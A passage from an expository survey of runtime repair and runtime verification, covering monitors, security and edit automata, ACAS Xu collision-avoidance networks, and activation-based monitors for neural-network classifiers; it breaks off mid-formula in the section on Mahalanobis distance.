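# Runtime repair of faulty software and neural networks

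## What runtime repair is

Runtime repair means detecting, locating and correcting faulty behaviour in a program or a neural network while the system keeps running. The usual alternative is to stop the system or tolerate the fault until its developers release a new version. Research on runtime repair developed in several fields, including operating systems, computer security and fault-tolerant computing, each with its own terms. *Automatic Software Repair* (Monperrus, 2018), a survey of software repair, lists healing, recovery, resilience, survival and rejuvenation as names for much the same activity.

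### From defect to failure

Programmers use "bug" for at least three different things, which anyone repairing a running system has to distinguish. A *defect* is a mistake in a program's code or design, or in what a network has learned, that can lead to wrong behaviour. An *error* is a wrong value or step inside the running system, whether or not anyone can see it. A *failure* is an error that has become visible as a crash, a wrong result or a harmful action. *Automatically Patching Errors in Deployed Software* (Perkins, Kim and colleagues, 2009) uses the three words in nearly this way. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) describes the same chain but calls a defect a "fault".

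Suppose a web server, a program that sends pages and files to browsers, has to read an index inside a video file to send part of the video. The file's header gives the number of entries in the index, and the server reads that many entries from a buffer, the block of memory that holds the file's contents. The code doesn't compare the number with the buffer's length. This missing comparison is the defect, and it can sit in the code for years without consequences because ordinary files carry the right number. Then someone uploads a file whose header gives 1,000 entries although the file holds ten. At the eleventh entry, the server reads past the end of the buffer and treats the bytes there as part of the index. This is the error, which isn't visible to anyone yet. The server keeps reading until it touches memory that the operating system never assigned to it, and the operating system kills the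 process. The failure occurs when the viewer's video stops as a result.

The example is simplified, but such flaws keep turning up. *Nginx* (2024), a notice from the security company Rapid7, describes one in the MP4 module of the widely used web server NGINX, where a specially made video file can make a worker process read past its buffer and terminate. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-32647* describes a later flaw in the same module that also lets a malicious file overwrite memory and, under certain conditions, run the attacker's code.

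Many errors never cause a failure. The program may overwrite a wrong value before using it, as Avižienis and colleagues point out, or never need it. When an error would cause a failure, a runtime repair has to act between the two. Perkins and colleagues aim to correct the run after the first error but before its effects have spread so far that failure is inevitable.

### Repair offline and repair during the run

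Most people picture offline repair when they hear that a company has fixed a bug. Someone reports the crash, and a developer reproduces it, finds the missing comparison, writes a patch and runs the tests. The company then releases a new version, and administrators install it and restart their servers. The advantages are that there is time to think and a person reviews the change.

It is also slow. Perkins and colleagues cite an average of 28 days for maintainers to develop and distribute a fix for a security flaw. That figure dates from 2009, and writing the patch is probably quicker today, but testing, release and installation still take time. Until the patch arrives, the standard defence is to terminate the program whenever a check detects an error, which interrupts service each time. An attacker can therefore keep the server down by sending the file repeatedly. One worker process may also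 serve many connections at once, and terminating it cuts them all off and erases any data held only in its memory. Some systems cannot stop safely. An aircraft cannot halt in mid-air while its software restarts, and switching off its collision-avoidance system leaves it flying towards the other aircraft.

More careful checking before release would reduce the need for runtime repair but not remove it. Leucker, writing on the monitoring of safety-critical software, gives several reasons why a verified program may still misbehave. The compiler may contain a defect, or the real environment may differ from the assumed one in timing or memory behaviour. Some applications are also assembled only at run time, when services from different providers connect, so nobody can analyse the whole beforehand.

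Because a runtime repair is made quickly, it is based on less evidence. Often no person reviews it, and it can cause a *regression*, in which behaviour that was correct before the repair becomes wrong.

### The five steps

A complete repair goes through five steps, whether a person, a program or a mixture of the two carries them out.

1. State the rule. Someone writes a *specification*, a statement precise enough for a machine to check, of what the system must or must not do. For the server it could be that no read goes outside the buffer. (Rules that something bad never happens are easier to check during a run than rules that something good eventually will.)
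2. Detect. A *monitor*, a component that watches the running system, reports that the system has violated the rule or may have done so.
3. Locate. The repairer works out which part of the program, or which earlier value, caused the error.
4. Correct. The repairer changes something so that the run can continue acceptably.
5. Check the result, and keep the change or undo it.

ClearView, which Perkins and colleagues built for Windows programs, has separate components that learn rules from normal runs, monitor for failures, look for learned rules that the program violates when it fails, generate patches that enforce those rules, and rank the patches by how the program behaves once patched.

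Detection and location are easy to confuse. Leucker gives the example of a monitor that detects a client program breaking a communication protocol. The cause cannot be determined from the alarm alone. If the client turns out to use an old version of the protocol, the server can fix the problem by switching to that version, but the switch would not help if the cause were different. Not every repair reaches the fourth step. Leucker notes that after a fatal error, a recovery system may only be able to store the diagnosis for offline treatment.

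### Networks, controllers and agents

A neural network is a function with a large number of adjustable constants. It takes a list of numbers and passes them through layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the values from the previous layer by its *weights*, adds a constant called a bias, and applies a fixed non-linear function to the sum. The result is the unit's *activation*. A common choice of function, the rectified linear unit or ReLU, keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero, so that one such layer computes

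$$V_i = \max(0,\; W_i V_{i-1} + B_i),$$

where $V_i$ is the list of activations in layer $i$, $W_i$ the table of its weights and $B_i$ its biases. Training adjusts the weights and biases, little by little, until the outputs on a set of example inputs come close to the desired ones. After training the weights normally stay fixed, while the activations are new for every input.

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) uses a toy network with one input, two hidden units and one output that always equals the input. The weights into the hidden units are 1 and −1, and so are the weights out of them. An input of 3 gives activations 3 and 0 and the output 3; an input of −2 gives activations 0 and 2 and the output −2. If training had left the last weight at −0.5, the network would still give the correct output for every positive input but would halve every negative one. The defect would be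 a single weight, and no line of code would be wrong. In a network with thousands of weights, nobody can find such a defect by reading the weights, and usually no single weight causes it.

A *controller* is a component that reads measurements at regular intervals and issues a command each time. In a learned controller, a neural network chooses the command. Each command affects what the controller measures next, so one wrong choice can lead to inputs that the system would otherwise never have received.

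A language model is a very large network that computes which piece of text is likely to come next, given the text so far. A *language-model agent* is a program that runs such a model in a loop. It treats some of the model's output as instructions to tools, for example to edit a file, query a database or send a message, then adds the result to the text and runs the model again. This matters for repair because the ordinary software between the model and the tools can inspect an instruction before carrying it out.

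### ACAS Xu

The standard test case for repairing learned controllers is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It takes seven inputs: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), the angle to the intruder, the intruder's heading, the speeds of both aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. From these it picks one of five advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left or strong right. A weak turn changes the heading by 1.5 degrees per second and a strong one by 3.

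The original design is a table of scores computed in advance for 120 million situations. At more than 2 gigabytes, it is too large for the certified computers on existing aircraft. Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, therefore trained 45 small networks to imitate it, one for each combination of the five previous advisories and nine values of the time to loss of vertical separation. The version that Katz and colleagues examined needs less than 3 megabytes in all. Each network takes the five remaining quantities, passes them through six hidden layers with 300 ReLU units in total, and returns five scores. The system chooses the advisory with the lowest score (Julian and colleagues use the opposite sign, so theirs chooses the highest). The computation must finish within the one second between advisories.

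Julian and colleagues report that in 10 million simulated encounters the networks did about as well as the table, with 14.5 near mid-air collisions per 100,000 encounters compared with 14.7, though the networks reversed the direction of a turn slightly more often. Simulation leaves some inputs untested. *Reluplex* presents a program of the same name that either proves that a network obeys a rule or finds an input that breaks it, and Katz and colleagues used it to test ten rules. Under the eighth rule, when vertical separation is large and the previous advisory was weak left, the network must output either clear of conflict or weak left again. After about eleven hours, Reluplex found an input for which the network did neither. The planned remedy was to retrain the network, which is an offline repair.

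Passing every such test would not prove a network safe in flight, because the rules concern single advisories and a collision depends on a sequence of them. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) points out that the networks had not been proven to prevent a collision from every starting position. Researchers still use the setting. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026), for example, works with HCAS, a related open-source system that has the same five advisories and 40 networks.

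### What a repair can change

Monperrus divides software repair into two kinds. The first changes the program's code, either offline or while the program runs. The second changes the program's state, broadly defined to include its input, and makes sense only while the program runs. If we include neural networks and controllers, there are five places to intervene.

The *input* comes first. The server can refuse the malformed video, or rewrite its header so that the number of entries fits.

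A repair can also change the program's *state*, the values it holds in memory. *Enhancing Server Availability and Security Through Failure-Oblivious Computing* (Rinard, Cadar and colleagues, 2004) describes an extreme example. When one of the modified servers tries to read outside a buffer, added code returns a made-up value and the server keeps running.

Changing the *code* means putting the missing comparison into the running process. ClearView inserts and removes patches of this sort without a restart.

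Repairing a network can mean changing either its outputs or its weights. One way to correct the outputs is to store the table's entries for regions where the network is known to be unreliable, and use them there instead. *Local Repair of Neural Networks Using Optimization* (2021) changes the weights of an ACAS Xu network so that it returns only "weak left" or "clear of conflict" in a chosen region of inputs.

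Finally, runtime repair can change the *action* a system is about to take. A separate component, often called a shield, can replace a dangerous turn before the aircraft executes it, and a similar check can hold back an agent's instruction to delete a database.

How long a change lasts depends on where it is made. A made-up value or a blocked turn handles only the current case and leaves the defect in place, so a defect that fails every time will fail again on the same input. A change to code or weights carries over to later inputs, including ones the system used to handle correctly. Someone looking only at the input −2 in the toy network could fix it by doubling the final weight, which would correct the output for all negative numbers. Doubling both outgoing weights would also fix −2, but would make the output wrong for every positive number.

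### Why one error shows and the other does not

The processor and the operating system detect the web server's error because they check every program's memory accesses against the rule that a process may touch only its own memory. The check works without anyone having foreseen the missing comparison. But it misses a stray read that stays within the server's own memory, and the server may then send out bytes that belong to someone else. Rinard and colleagues catch such reads with a compiler that adds a check for invalid memory accesses. This check is easy to write because a read is either inside the buffer or outside it.

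ACAS Xu has no equivalent. For any five input numbers, the network does the same kind of arithmetic and returns five scores, the lowest of which always selects a legal advisory. An advisory such as "strong left" is wrong only in relation to where the intruder is, so the software can give a wrong one without crashing or raising a warning. Avižienis and colleagues call this an unsignalled failure. *DeepSafe* (2017) reports inputs for which one of the 45 networks gave strong left instead of strong right. Specialists were still needed to judge how much these mistakes mattered, and they considered the examples close-range or borderline cases of little importance.

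Such disagreements with the table are common. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (Boniol, Brunel and colleagues, 2026) compared five of the networks with the table point by point. The networks agreed with the table in 92 to 99 percent of cases where its advisory was clear of conflict, but in only 57 to 70 percent of cases where it was a turn. This is consistent with the good results in simulation, since a strong left in place of a weak left counts as a mismatch but may still avoid the intruder. A mismatch is therefore poor evidence of danger, though a good average also gives little assurance that a particular advisory is right.

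Monperrus stresses that a runtime check has to be available in production, which rules out test suites. Here, a monitor couldn't look up the right answers during the flight because the table containing them was too big to carry. Boniol and colleagues have since compressed the table's advisories, without the scores, into about 12 megabytes with no loss. But an aircraft carrying the compressed table hardly needs the network when it faces a single intruder. Most learned systems have no such table, so their monitors have to rely on general rules.

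Those rules can also be wrong. Boniol and colleagues checked the ten rules from *Reluplex* against the tables themselves, including some previous advisories that the original tests had left out, and found that four failed for at least one table. A monitor that enforced these four everywhere would raise an alarm over advisories that come directly from the reference design, and someone would have to decide whether the rule or the design was at fault.

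## Stating the rule and monitoring a program against it

A monitor checks a *trace*, the recorded sequence of a run's events or states. The trace needs only the events that the rule concerns. For a rule about files, these are the calls that open, write to or close a file. Leucker assigns the recording to a separate logging layer, which may be extra code inside the program or an external logger that reads, for example, network traffic. A tool usually generates the monitor by translating a written rule into checking code.

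### Safety and liveness

A rule divides all possible traces, finite and infinite, into allowed and forbidden ones. Let $P$ be the set of allowed traces, and let $uw$ be the finite trace $u$ followed by the continuation $w$. A *safety property* is a rule that something bad never happens. A trace that breaks such a rule does so after finitely many steps, and nothing later can make up for it:

$$\sigma \notin P \;\Longrightarrow\; \text{some finite beginning } u \text{ of } \sigma \text{ has } uw \notin P \text{ for every } w.$$

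"No read goes outside the buffer" is a safety property, because the program cannot take back a stray read. A *liveness property* is a rule that something good eventually happens. Every finite trace can then still turn out well:

$$\text{for every finite } u \text{ there is a } w \text{ with } uw \in P.$$

"Every request eventually gets an answer" is a liveness property because, however long a request has waited, the answer could still come in the next step. Many practical rules combine safety and liveness. "Every request gets exactly one answer" forbids a second answer, which is a safety property, and requires a first, which is a liveness property. Bowen Alpern and Fred Schneider proved that every rule about single traces can be split into a safety property and a liveness property.

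### A monitor for closed files

Suppose a program must not write to a file after closing it. A state machine with three states, *open*, *closed* and *violated*, can check this. It starts in *open* when the program opens the file and moves to *closed* when the program closes it. A write in *open* doesn't change the state, but a write in *closed* moves the machine to *violated*, where it stays. The machine doesn't need to store the trace, because its current state holds everything about the past that it needs to check the rule.

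A program that uses two files, a and b, needs one machine for each:

| Event | Machine for a | Machine for b |
|---|---|---|
| open a | open | not started |
| open b | open | open |
| write a | open | open |
| close a | closed | open |
| write b | closed | open |
| write a | violated | open |

The last event breaks the rule. The write to b just before it is allowed because the close it follows was of a different file. A single machine for all files would have raised a false alarm at that write.

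*A Generic and Efficient Python Runtime Verification System and its Large-scale Evaluation* (Shen, Yaseen and colleagues, 2025) presents PyMOP, which automatically splits the trace by object. Splitting is harder when a rule relates several objects, such as a dictionary and an iterator that steps through its entries, because the system has to follow every relevant combination. PyMOP's fastest algorithm analyses the rule beforehand to avoid creating monitors that could never reach a violation. PyMOP also deletes a monitor once the program has discarded the objects that a violation would need.

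### Three verdicts

During a run, the monitor has only a finite beginning of the trace, so "not violated so far" doesn't mean "satisfied". Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, in *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*, therefore allow a monitor three verdicts on a finite trace:

- *violated*, if no continuation obeys the rule;
- *satisfied*, if every continuation obeys it;
- *undecided* in all other cases.

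For file a, the verdict is undecided until the last event and violated from then on. It could not have been satisfied while the program was still able to write to the file. Other rules can be satisfied while the program is still running. For example, the rule that nothing bad may happen before a program has initialised is satisfied for good once the program initialises without incident, and the monitor can then be switched off.

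Bauer and colleagues write their rules in linear temporal logic, which adds operators such as $\mathbf{G}$ ("always from now on") and $\mathbf{F}$ ("eventually") to ordinary logic. The file rule becomes

$$\mathbf{G}(\mathit{close} \rightarrow \mathbf{G}\,\neg \mathit{write}).$$

Their procedure turns such a formula into the smallest deterministic state machine that gives the three verdicts. Almost all the machines for a published collection of common rules had fewer than 100 states and transitions combined.

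The machine also gives its verdict as early as possible, sometimes before anything visibly bad happens. Suppose the program must also write a final line to the file at some point. If it closes the file without writing that line, it can no longer obey both rules, so the monitor reports a violation when the file closes. An early verdict leaves more time to repair the program before it fails.

A monitor checking the rule "every request eventually gets an answer" stays undecided forever, because an open request may still get its answer and a new request may always arrive and get none. A four-valued version of the logic splits "undecided" into "possibly true" and "possibly false". The monitor can then at least show that a request is waiting, but a repairer still can't tell from this when to act.

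### What stopping a program can enforce

A monitor that reports a write to a closed file after it happens is enough to find defects. To prevent the write, the monitor has to receive the call before it takes effect and be able to stop it.

In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider worked out what a mechanism can enforce if it watches each step of a program and can only terminate the program. Schneider represents the rule as a state machine called a *security automaton*. Schneider's example is a rule against sending messages after reading a file, meant to stop a downloaded program from leaking data. The automaton has one state for "no file read yet" and one for "file read". The second state has no transition for a send, so if the program attempts one, the mechanism terminates the program before the message is sent.

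These monitors can enforce only safety properties, for three reasons. A monitor observes only the current run, so the rule must be about single runs. It has no information about the future, so it cannot allow a bad beginning that the program might later correct, because the program might stop first. And it must reject a bad run after finitely many steps if it is to reject it at all. Together, these conditions define a safety property.

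Some safety properties cannot be enforced either. Basin, Jugé and colleagues, in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, distinguish the actions a mechanism can prevent from those it can only observe, such as the tick of a clock. In their example, a mechanism can enforce the rule that nobody may log in for three time units after a failure, by counting ticks and refusing logins until enough have passed. But it can only detect violations of the rule that a delivery must follow every request within three time units. If no delivery has come by the third tick, the next tick breaks the rule, and terminating the program does not stop the clock.

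### Suppressing and inserting actions

Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2003), in *Edit Automata*, treat the monitor as an editor that receives the actions a program wants to carry out and passes on a possibly different sequence. They require two things of it:

- *Soundness*: every sequence that comes out obeys the rule.
- *Transparency*: if the sequence that goes in already obeys the rule, what comes out has the same meaning.

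Soundness alone is of little use, since a monitor that blocks everything is sound. Transparency corresponds to the requirement that a repair cause no regressions.

Ligatti and colleagues compare four kinds of machine. A truncation automaton, like Schneider's, can only halt the program. A suppression automaton can also drop single actions and let the program continue. An insertion automaton can halt the program or add actions of its own, and an *edit automaton* can do all three.

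How much the extra powers help depends on how strictly "the same meaning" is interpreted. If the monitor must pass on each action of a correct run before it processes the next, and the program may attempt any sequence of actions, then all four machines enforce exactly the safety properties. When a rule is not a safety property, some forbidden beginning can still be extended to a correct run. The monitor has to alter that beginning in case the program stops there, but if the program then continues correctly, the monitor has already interfered with a correct run.

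Suppression and insertion automata can enforce more rules if different sequences can count as equivalent. In one example, users must log in with authentication. A suppression automaton can drop an unauthenticated login, because a proper login afterwards would have made it redundant. In another, cable-car passengers must show a ticket to the driver or the conductor, before or after boarding. When someone boards without having shown one, an insertion automaton adds "show ticket to driver", which does no harm if the passenger shows it again later.

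Neither power alone is enough for a transaction. Ligatti and colleagues describe a market where a customer who takes *n* apples must pay for *n* apples, either before or after taking them. A suppression automaton fails when the customer takes the apples first. It cannot allow that action, because the customer may never pay, and it cannot suppress the action, because the customer may then pay for nothing.

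An edit automaton holds the action back. If the program issues *pay(3)*, *browse* and *take(3)*, the automaton withholds the payment and records its amount. It lets *browse* through, which is unrelated to the sale, and when *take(3)* arrives, it releases *take(3)* and *pay(3)* together. The market receives *browse, take(3), pay(3)*, which counts as equivalent to the sequence the program issued, so the automaton is transparent on this run. If the program instead issues *take(3)* and then *browse*, the automaton gives a warning and aborts the transaction. Nothing needs to be undone, because the automaton withheld *take(3)* and the apples never left the stall.

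The same technique proves that an edit automaton can enforce any property of finite runs for which a program can decide whether a given sequence complies. The automaton withholds all actions until the sequence so far obeys the rule, then releases them. In practice, a monitor cannot always withhold actions. For example, a program that reads an account balance to decide what to pay cannot continue until the read returns a value, so the monitor cannot hold the read back. Ligatti and colleagues recommend the strict reading for such interactive programs, under which only safety properties can be enforced.

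Soundness and transparency also put almost no constraint on what happens to an incorrect run, the case that matters most for repair, beyond requiring that the output obey the rule. The theorem's construction releases the longest correct beginning and withholds the rest, even if most of the rest was harmless.

The monitor also cannot insert an action that requires a secret key it doesn't have, or check a device that the program reaches directly. It has to be isolated from the program too. In the web server, a malicious file that exploits a defect to overwrite memory could also overwrite a monitor in the same process.

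### Rules that stay out of reach

A monitor that has to act during the run can't detect a violation of a liveness property that has no deadline, because the awaited event could always still happen later. The usual remedy is to set a deadline. In Schneider's example of availability, "nobody waits for ever" becomes a safety property only when it is changed to "nobody waits longer than a fixed maximum". Someone must then choose the maximum. One that is too short causes false alarms whenever the system is merely slow, and one that is too long leaves a stuck program stuck until the time runs out. Even with a deadline, stopping the program doesn't produce the missing answer, as Basin and colleagues show, so a repair would have to supply it.

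Secrecy is also difficult to monitor, because whether a program leaks a secret depends on what it would have done in other runs. A program that prints 7 whatever the password is reveals nothing, but one that prints 7 only for passwords beginning with 7 leaks part of the secret. When the password does begin with 7, both programs produce the same trace, so a monitor watching that run can't tell them apart. Schneider points out that monitors said to prevent such leaks enforce a stricter rule about single runs. For example, the ban on sending after reading also blocks messages that have nothing to do with the file.

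The rule that a program's answer must be right looks like an ordinary safety property, because a program cannot take back a wrong answer, but there may be no way to check it. Basin and colleagues count a rule as enforceable only if some procedure always finishes and either accepts or rejects the next action. This is easy for a sorting program, whose output must be in order and contain the same entries as the input. There is no comparable check on board the aircraft for an ACAS Xu advisory.

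### Where rules come from

The rules that take the least effort are those that hold for every program. Processors, operating systems and language runtimes already enforce many of them, including the limits on memory access that stopped the web server. Python, for instance, blocks writes to a closed file. Type checks similarly prevent a program from, say, dividing by a piece of text. Alarms from these checks are nearly always justified. But the checks don't test whether a program does what it is meant to do, so a server that sends a customer someone else's invoice can still pass them.

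An *assertion* is a condition that a developer writes into the code, for example that the number of index entries does not exceed what the buffer holds. Assertions can express what a specific program is meant to do. But developers can only assert conditions they have thought of, and a developer who had thought of the oversized number would probably have written the missing comparison.

Rules can also come from documentation, and there are figures on how often these rules are wrong. Shen and colleagues searched the documentation of Python and its libraries for words such as "must", "should" and "only", and wrote 73 rules by hand, three of them adapted from an earlier tool. One rule is based on a warning in Python's manual against checking whether a user may open a file and then opening it, because an attacker can swap the file in between. The monitor found this pattern in MyCLI, a command-line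 program for databases, in a function that reads a password file. The developers accepted a fix that opens the file without checking first and handles any error.

Of 240 distinct violations that Shen and colleagues inspected, 121 were real defects, 103 were false alarms, and 16 were too difficult to judge. Some false alarms came from rules that were too strict, such as one that required a shutdown call before closing a network connection, which custom connections may not need. Others occurred because the monitor had missed relevant events or the developers had good reason to ignore the advice. A programmer can dismiss a false alarm during testing, but an automatic repair based on these rules would have changed correct code in more than four out of ten cases. Many of the real defects were also mild. For example, the rule behind the most reports to developers concerns a slow way of looking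 up a key.

Tools such as ClearView can also learn invariants by recording normal runs. An invariant is a condition that holds at a given point of a program in every correct run. Learning invariants spares developers from writing them by hand, but a condition that held in every recorded run may be a coincidence, and an unusual but legitimate input can then violate it.

A reference implementation, a second program for the same task, comes closest to checking whether the answer is right. The monitor runs both programs and compares their results. The second program must fit within the computing resources available at run time, which the original ACAS Xu table did not. A mismatch does not show which program is wrong, and a mistake that both programs share produces no mismatch.

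For systems that move, heat or pump something, physical limits provide rules that don't depend on the software. An aircraft turning at 3 degrees per second cannot reverse its heading between two readings a second apart, so if the readings show a reversal, at least one of them is wrong. These rules are reliable but loose, and they can miss a dangerous turn that is within the aircraft's physical limits. Leucker adds another source of rules, the assumptions behind a partial proof of correctness. If a proof holds only while messages arrive in order, a monitor can check that they do.

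### What monitoring costs

Moving a state machine from one state to the next takes little time. In the experiments of *Runtime Verification via Rational Monitor with Imperfect Information* (2024), checking time grew linearly with the length of the trace, so a longer history did not increase the time needed to check the next event. Intercepting the events and finding the right monitor for each one can take far longer.

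Shen and colleagues ran the tests of 1,463 Python projects with all 73 rules switched on. With their fastest algorithm, the median project took 5.78 times as long as without monitoring, the mean was 12.33 times, and the worst case was 849 times. A simpler algorithm, which searches through all the objects encountered so far, averaged 34 times, with a worst case of 5,500. The median test suite took only about a second unmonitored, so fixed start-up time strongly affects these ratios, and a long-running server with a handful of rules would probably slow down much less. Still, a program that has to respond within a fixed time could not run with the current set of rules switched on.

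Simpler ways of intercepting calls can miss errors. PyMOP can replace functions with versions that report each call, but this method does not reach some of Python's built-in types, and it found 742 violations. With an extension that also covers those types, PyMOP found 5,813, and the extension took no longer to set up.

For systems with many components running at once, *Runtime Instrumentation for Reactive Components (Extended Version)* (2024) reports that checking takes about 5 microseconds per event. The arrangement of the monitors mattered more than the speed of a single check. In a test with 100,000 worker processes and a load that came in pulses, centralised monitoring crashed. Checks placed inside the components and RIARC, the paper's own method, both kept working, with nearly the same delay.

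Monitors for a language-model agent can run when the agent calls a tool. *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (2026) reports that a guarded call on a laptop processor took 298 microseconds with no monitors and 1,167 with eight. Even the longer time is small compared with the time a language model typically needs to write the call. But the monitors in this test returned immediately, so the figures include only the time spent in the surrounding framework, not the time needed for actual checks.

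## Detecting wrong outputs of a neural network

A network that classifies traffic signs returns a score for each kind of sign, and the software picks the kind with the highest score. If glare on a stop sign causes a speed limit to score highest, the software picks the speed limit and, as with a wrong ACAS Xu advisory, nothing raises an exception. To detect the mistake directly, a monitor would have to compare the output with the sign's true class. Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan (2023) point out in *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)* that this ground truth is not available while the system runs.

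Monitors therefore look for signs that often accompany a mistake. They can compare the input with the training data, examine the network's confidence or activations, or check whether successive outputs are consistent with each other and with the laws of physics. *Runtime Verification for Deep Learning Systems* (Torpmann-Hagen, Riegler and colleagues, 2025) calls such signs surrogates and notes that researchers do not yet fully understand where they work.

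### Consistency over time and with physics

Checking a sequence of outputs requires no knowledge of the network's internals. *Toward Runtime Assurance of Complex Systems with AI Components* (He, Schumann and Yu, 2022) applies such checks to a network that guides a taxiing aircraft. The network uses camera images to estimate the aircraft's distance from the runway's centreline and its heading error. One rule sets a limit on the estimated distance. Another raises an alarm if a heading error of more than 10 degrees persists for about ten seconds. Shorter errors don't matter much, because the steering controller corrects them. An alarm can switch the aircraft to a backup controller.

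The limits are hard to choose. When He and colleagues simulated runs from various starting positions, almost none stayed within 30 feet of the centreline, about half stayed within 40 feet, and all stayed within 50. A monitor set to 30 feet would have raised an alarm on nearly every run.

These rules also catch only implausible outputs. If the network keeps placing the aircraft two metres to the left of its true position, the estimates are consistent with one another and with the laws of motion, so the rules do not detect the error. Waiting for later outputs also delays detection. If a camera delivers ten pictures a second, a check that needs ten pictures takes a second, and a car at 100 kilometres per hour covers about 28 metres in that time.

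### Confidence

Classifiers usually convert their scores $x_1, \dots, x_n$ into numbers that look like probabilities. The *softmax* function gives class $i$ the value

$$\sigma_i = \frac{e^{x_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{x_j/T}},$$

where the temperature $T$ is normally 1. Scores of 5, 1 and 0, for example, give the first class a value of 0.98. The simplest confidence monitor warns when the highest value falls below a threshold.

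Softmax only compares the classes with one another, however, and its values always add up to 1, so a picture that belongs to none of the classes can still get a high value for one of them. Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan trained networks to recognise handwritten digits and tested them on 10,000 pictures of clothes. About 4,000 got a value between 0.95 and 1 for some digit.

A higher temperature brings the values closer together. At $T = 3$, the scores 5, 1 and 0 give the first class only 0.69. With this temperature and a threshold of 0.6, the monitor filtered out many of the clothes without losing performance on the digits. But the test used only clothes as unfamiliar pictures, which the tutorial describes as poor practice, so the same threshold may not work for other unfamiliar pictures.

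### Activation patterns

A monitor can also examine how the network arrived at its answer. Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka (2018), in *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns*, build such a monitor after training, when the weights no longer change:

1. Choose a layer of ReLU units close to the output, where units generally respond to high-level features of the picture.
2. Run the training inputs through the network again and keep those it classifies correctly.
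3. For each of these inputs, write 1 for every unit whose activation is above zero and 0 for every other unit.
4. Store the resulting patterns separately for each class.
5. Add every pattern that differs from a stored one in at most $\gamma$ places. The number of differing places is called the *Hamming distance*.
6. During operation, look up each new pattern in the set for the class that the network chose, and warn if it isn't there.

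Suppose the layer has three units and every stop sign in the training data produced the pattern 001. With $\gamma = 0$, the monitor accepts only 001 for a stop sign. With $\gamma = 1$, it also accepts 101, 011 and 000. If the network classifies a new picture as a stop sign but the layer produces 110, the monitor warns for either value of $\gamma$.

A layer of 40 units has about a trillion possible patterns, so the sets can become very large. Cheng and colleagues store each set as a binary decision diagram, a graph that checks a pattern one digit at a time and merges parts that many patterns share. Lookup time grows at most in proportion to the number of monitored units, however many patterns the set contains. The diagrams become impractical beyond about 200 units, so in larger layers the monitor covers only the units that most affect the score of the class.

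If $\gamma$ is too small, the monitor warns about many ordinary inputs, and if it is too large, almost every pattern counts as familiar. Cheng and colleagues tune it on labelled validation images that were not used in training, increasing $\gamma$ until a warning is likely to mean a misclassification.

### How many errors the patterns revealed

The traffic-sign network misclassified 3.27 percent of the validation images. At $\gamma = 3$, the monitor warned on 4.58 percent of the images it checked, and the network had misclassified 54.54 percent of those. Multiplying the last two figures gives the share of images that were both flagged and wrong:

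$$0.0458 \times 0.5454 \approx 0.0250.$$

The monitor caught about 76 percent of the errors (2.50 percent divided by the error rate of 3.27 percent) and raised false alarms on another 2.08 percent of the images.

This estimate is rough because the error rate covers all 43 kinds of sign, while the monitor covered only stop signs and a quarter of the layer's 84 units. The same calculation for $\gamma = 0$ gives an impossible 102 percent. All the monitor's published percentages are consistent with a set of 240 images. If the set was that size, the monitor gave 11 warnings at $\gamma = 3$, six of them correct, and 79 warnings at $\gamma = 0$, eight of them correct. There would then have been at least eight errors, so the monitor would have caught at most 75 percent of them at $\gamma = 3$. With so few errors, one more or less changes the result considerably.

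The results for handwritten digits are firmer, because that monitor covered all ten classes and all 40 units of its layer. The network misclassified 1.19 percent of the digits, and the last column follows from the same calculation as before:

| Allowed distance $\gamma$ | Images flagged | Flagged images that were misclassified | Share of all errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.66% | 10.70% | 69% |
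| 1 | 2.01% | 21.89% | 37% |
| 2 | 0.60% | 31.66% | 16% |

A larger $\gamma$ makes each warning more trustworthy, but the monitor misses more errors. At $\gamma = 2$ it missed 84 percent of them, and about two thirds of its warnings were still false alarms. Cheng and colleagues stress that a warning always means the pattern is absent from the stored set. But an unfamiliar pattern can still lead to the right class. The figures date from 2018 and come from small networks, so they illustrate the trade-off but are a weaker guide to how a monitor would perform today.

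### Boxes of activation values

A pattern records whether each unit is on but not how strongly it is activated. In the toy network that returns its own input, the inputs 3 and 3,000 produce the same pattern. A *box* monitor instead stores the lowest and highest activation of each unit and checks whether new activations fall within these ranges.

Wu, Falcone and Bensalem (2021), in *Customizable Reference Runtime Monitoring of Neural Networks using Resolution Boxes*, build boxes from the network's mistakes as well as its successes. For each class, they collect the activations of training inputs that the network correctly assigned to that class and, separately, of inputs that it wrongly assigned to it. They divide each collection into clusters of similar activations and draw a box around each cluster. The monitor then gives one of three verdicts:

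- *accept*, if the new activations lie only in a box for correct classifications;
- *uncertain*, if they lie in boxes of both kinds;
- *reject* in all other cases.

In a small example with two units, the activations of correctly classified inputs of class 1 form two clusters, each enclosed in a box. The first box runs from 0.078 to 0.222 for the first unit and from 0.062 to 0.162 for the second. The other box runs from 0.69 to 0.79 for the first unit and from 0.61 to 0.71 for the second. The misclassified inputs lie between them, in a box from 0.289 to 0.389 and from 0.281 to 0.381. The monitor accepts an input with activations (0.14, 0.13), which is in the first box, and rejects one with (0.58, 0.56), which is outside all three boxes. A single box around all the correctly classified inputs would have contained the second input, so the monitor would have accepted it.

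Wu and colleagues tested 480 such monitors on 10,000 images of digits and 10,000 of clothes. The monitors raised very few false alarms, but they accepted a very large number of inputs they should have rejected, because most of the boxes were too big. Smaller clusters made the boxes tighter, so the monitors caught more of these inputs. But if the clusters are as small as possible, each box surrounds a single training input and almost any new input falls outside the boxes.

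Boxes also check each unit separately. If two units normally rise and fall together, an input that makes one high and the other low may still be within both ranges. The *Mahalanobis distance* takes such relations into account:

$$d(v) = \sqrt{(v - \mu)^{\top}\, \Sigma^{-1} (v - \mu)},$$

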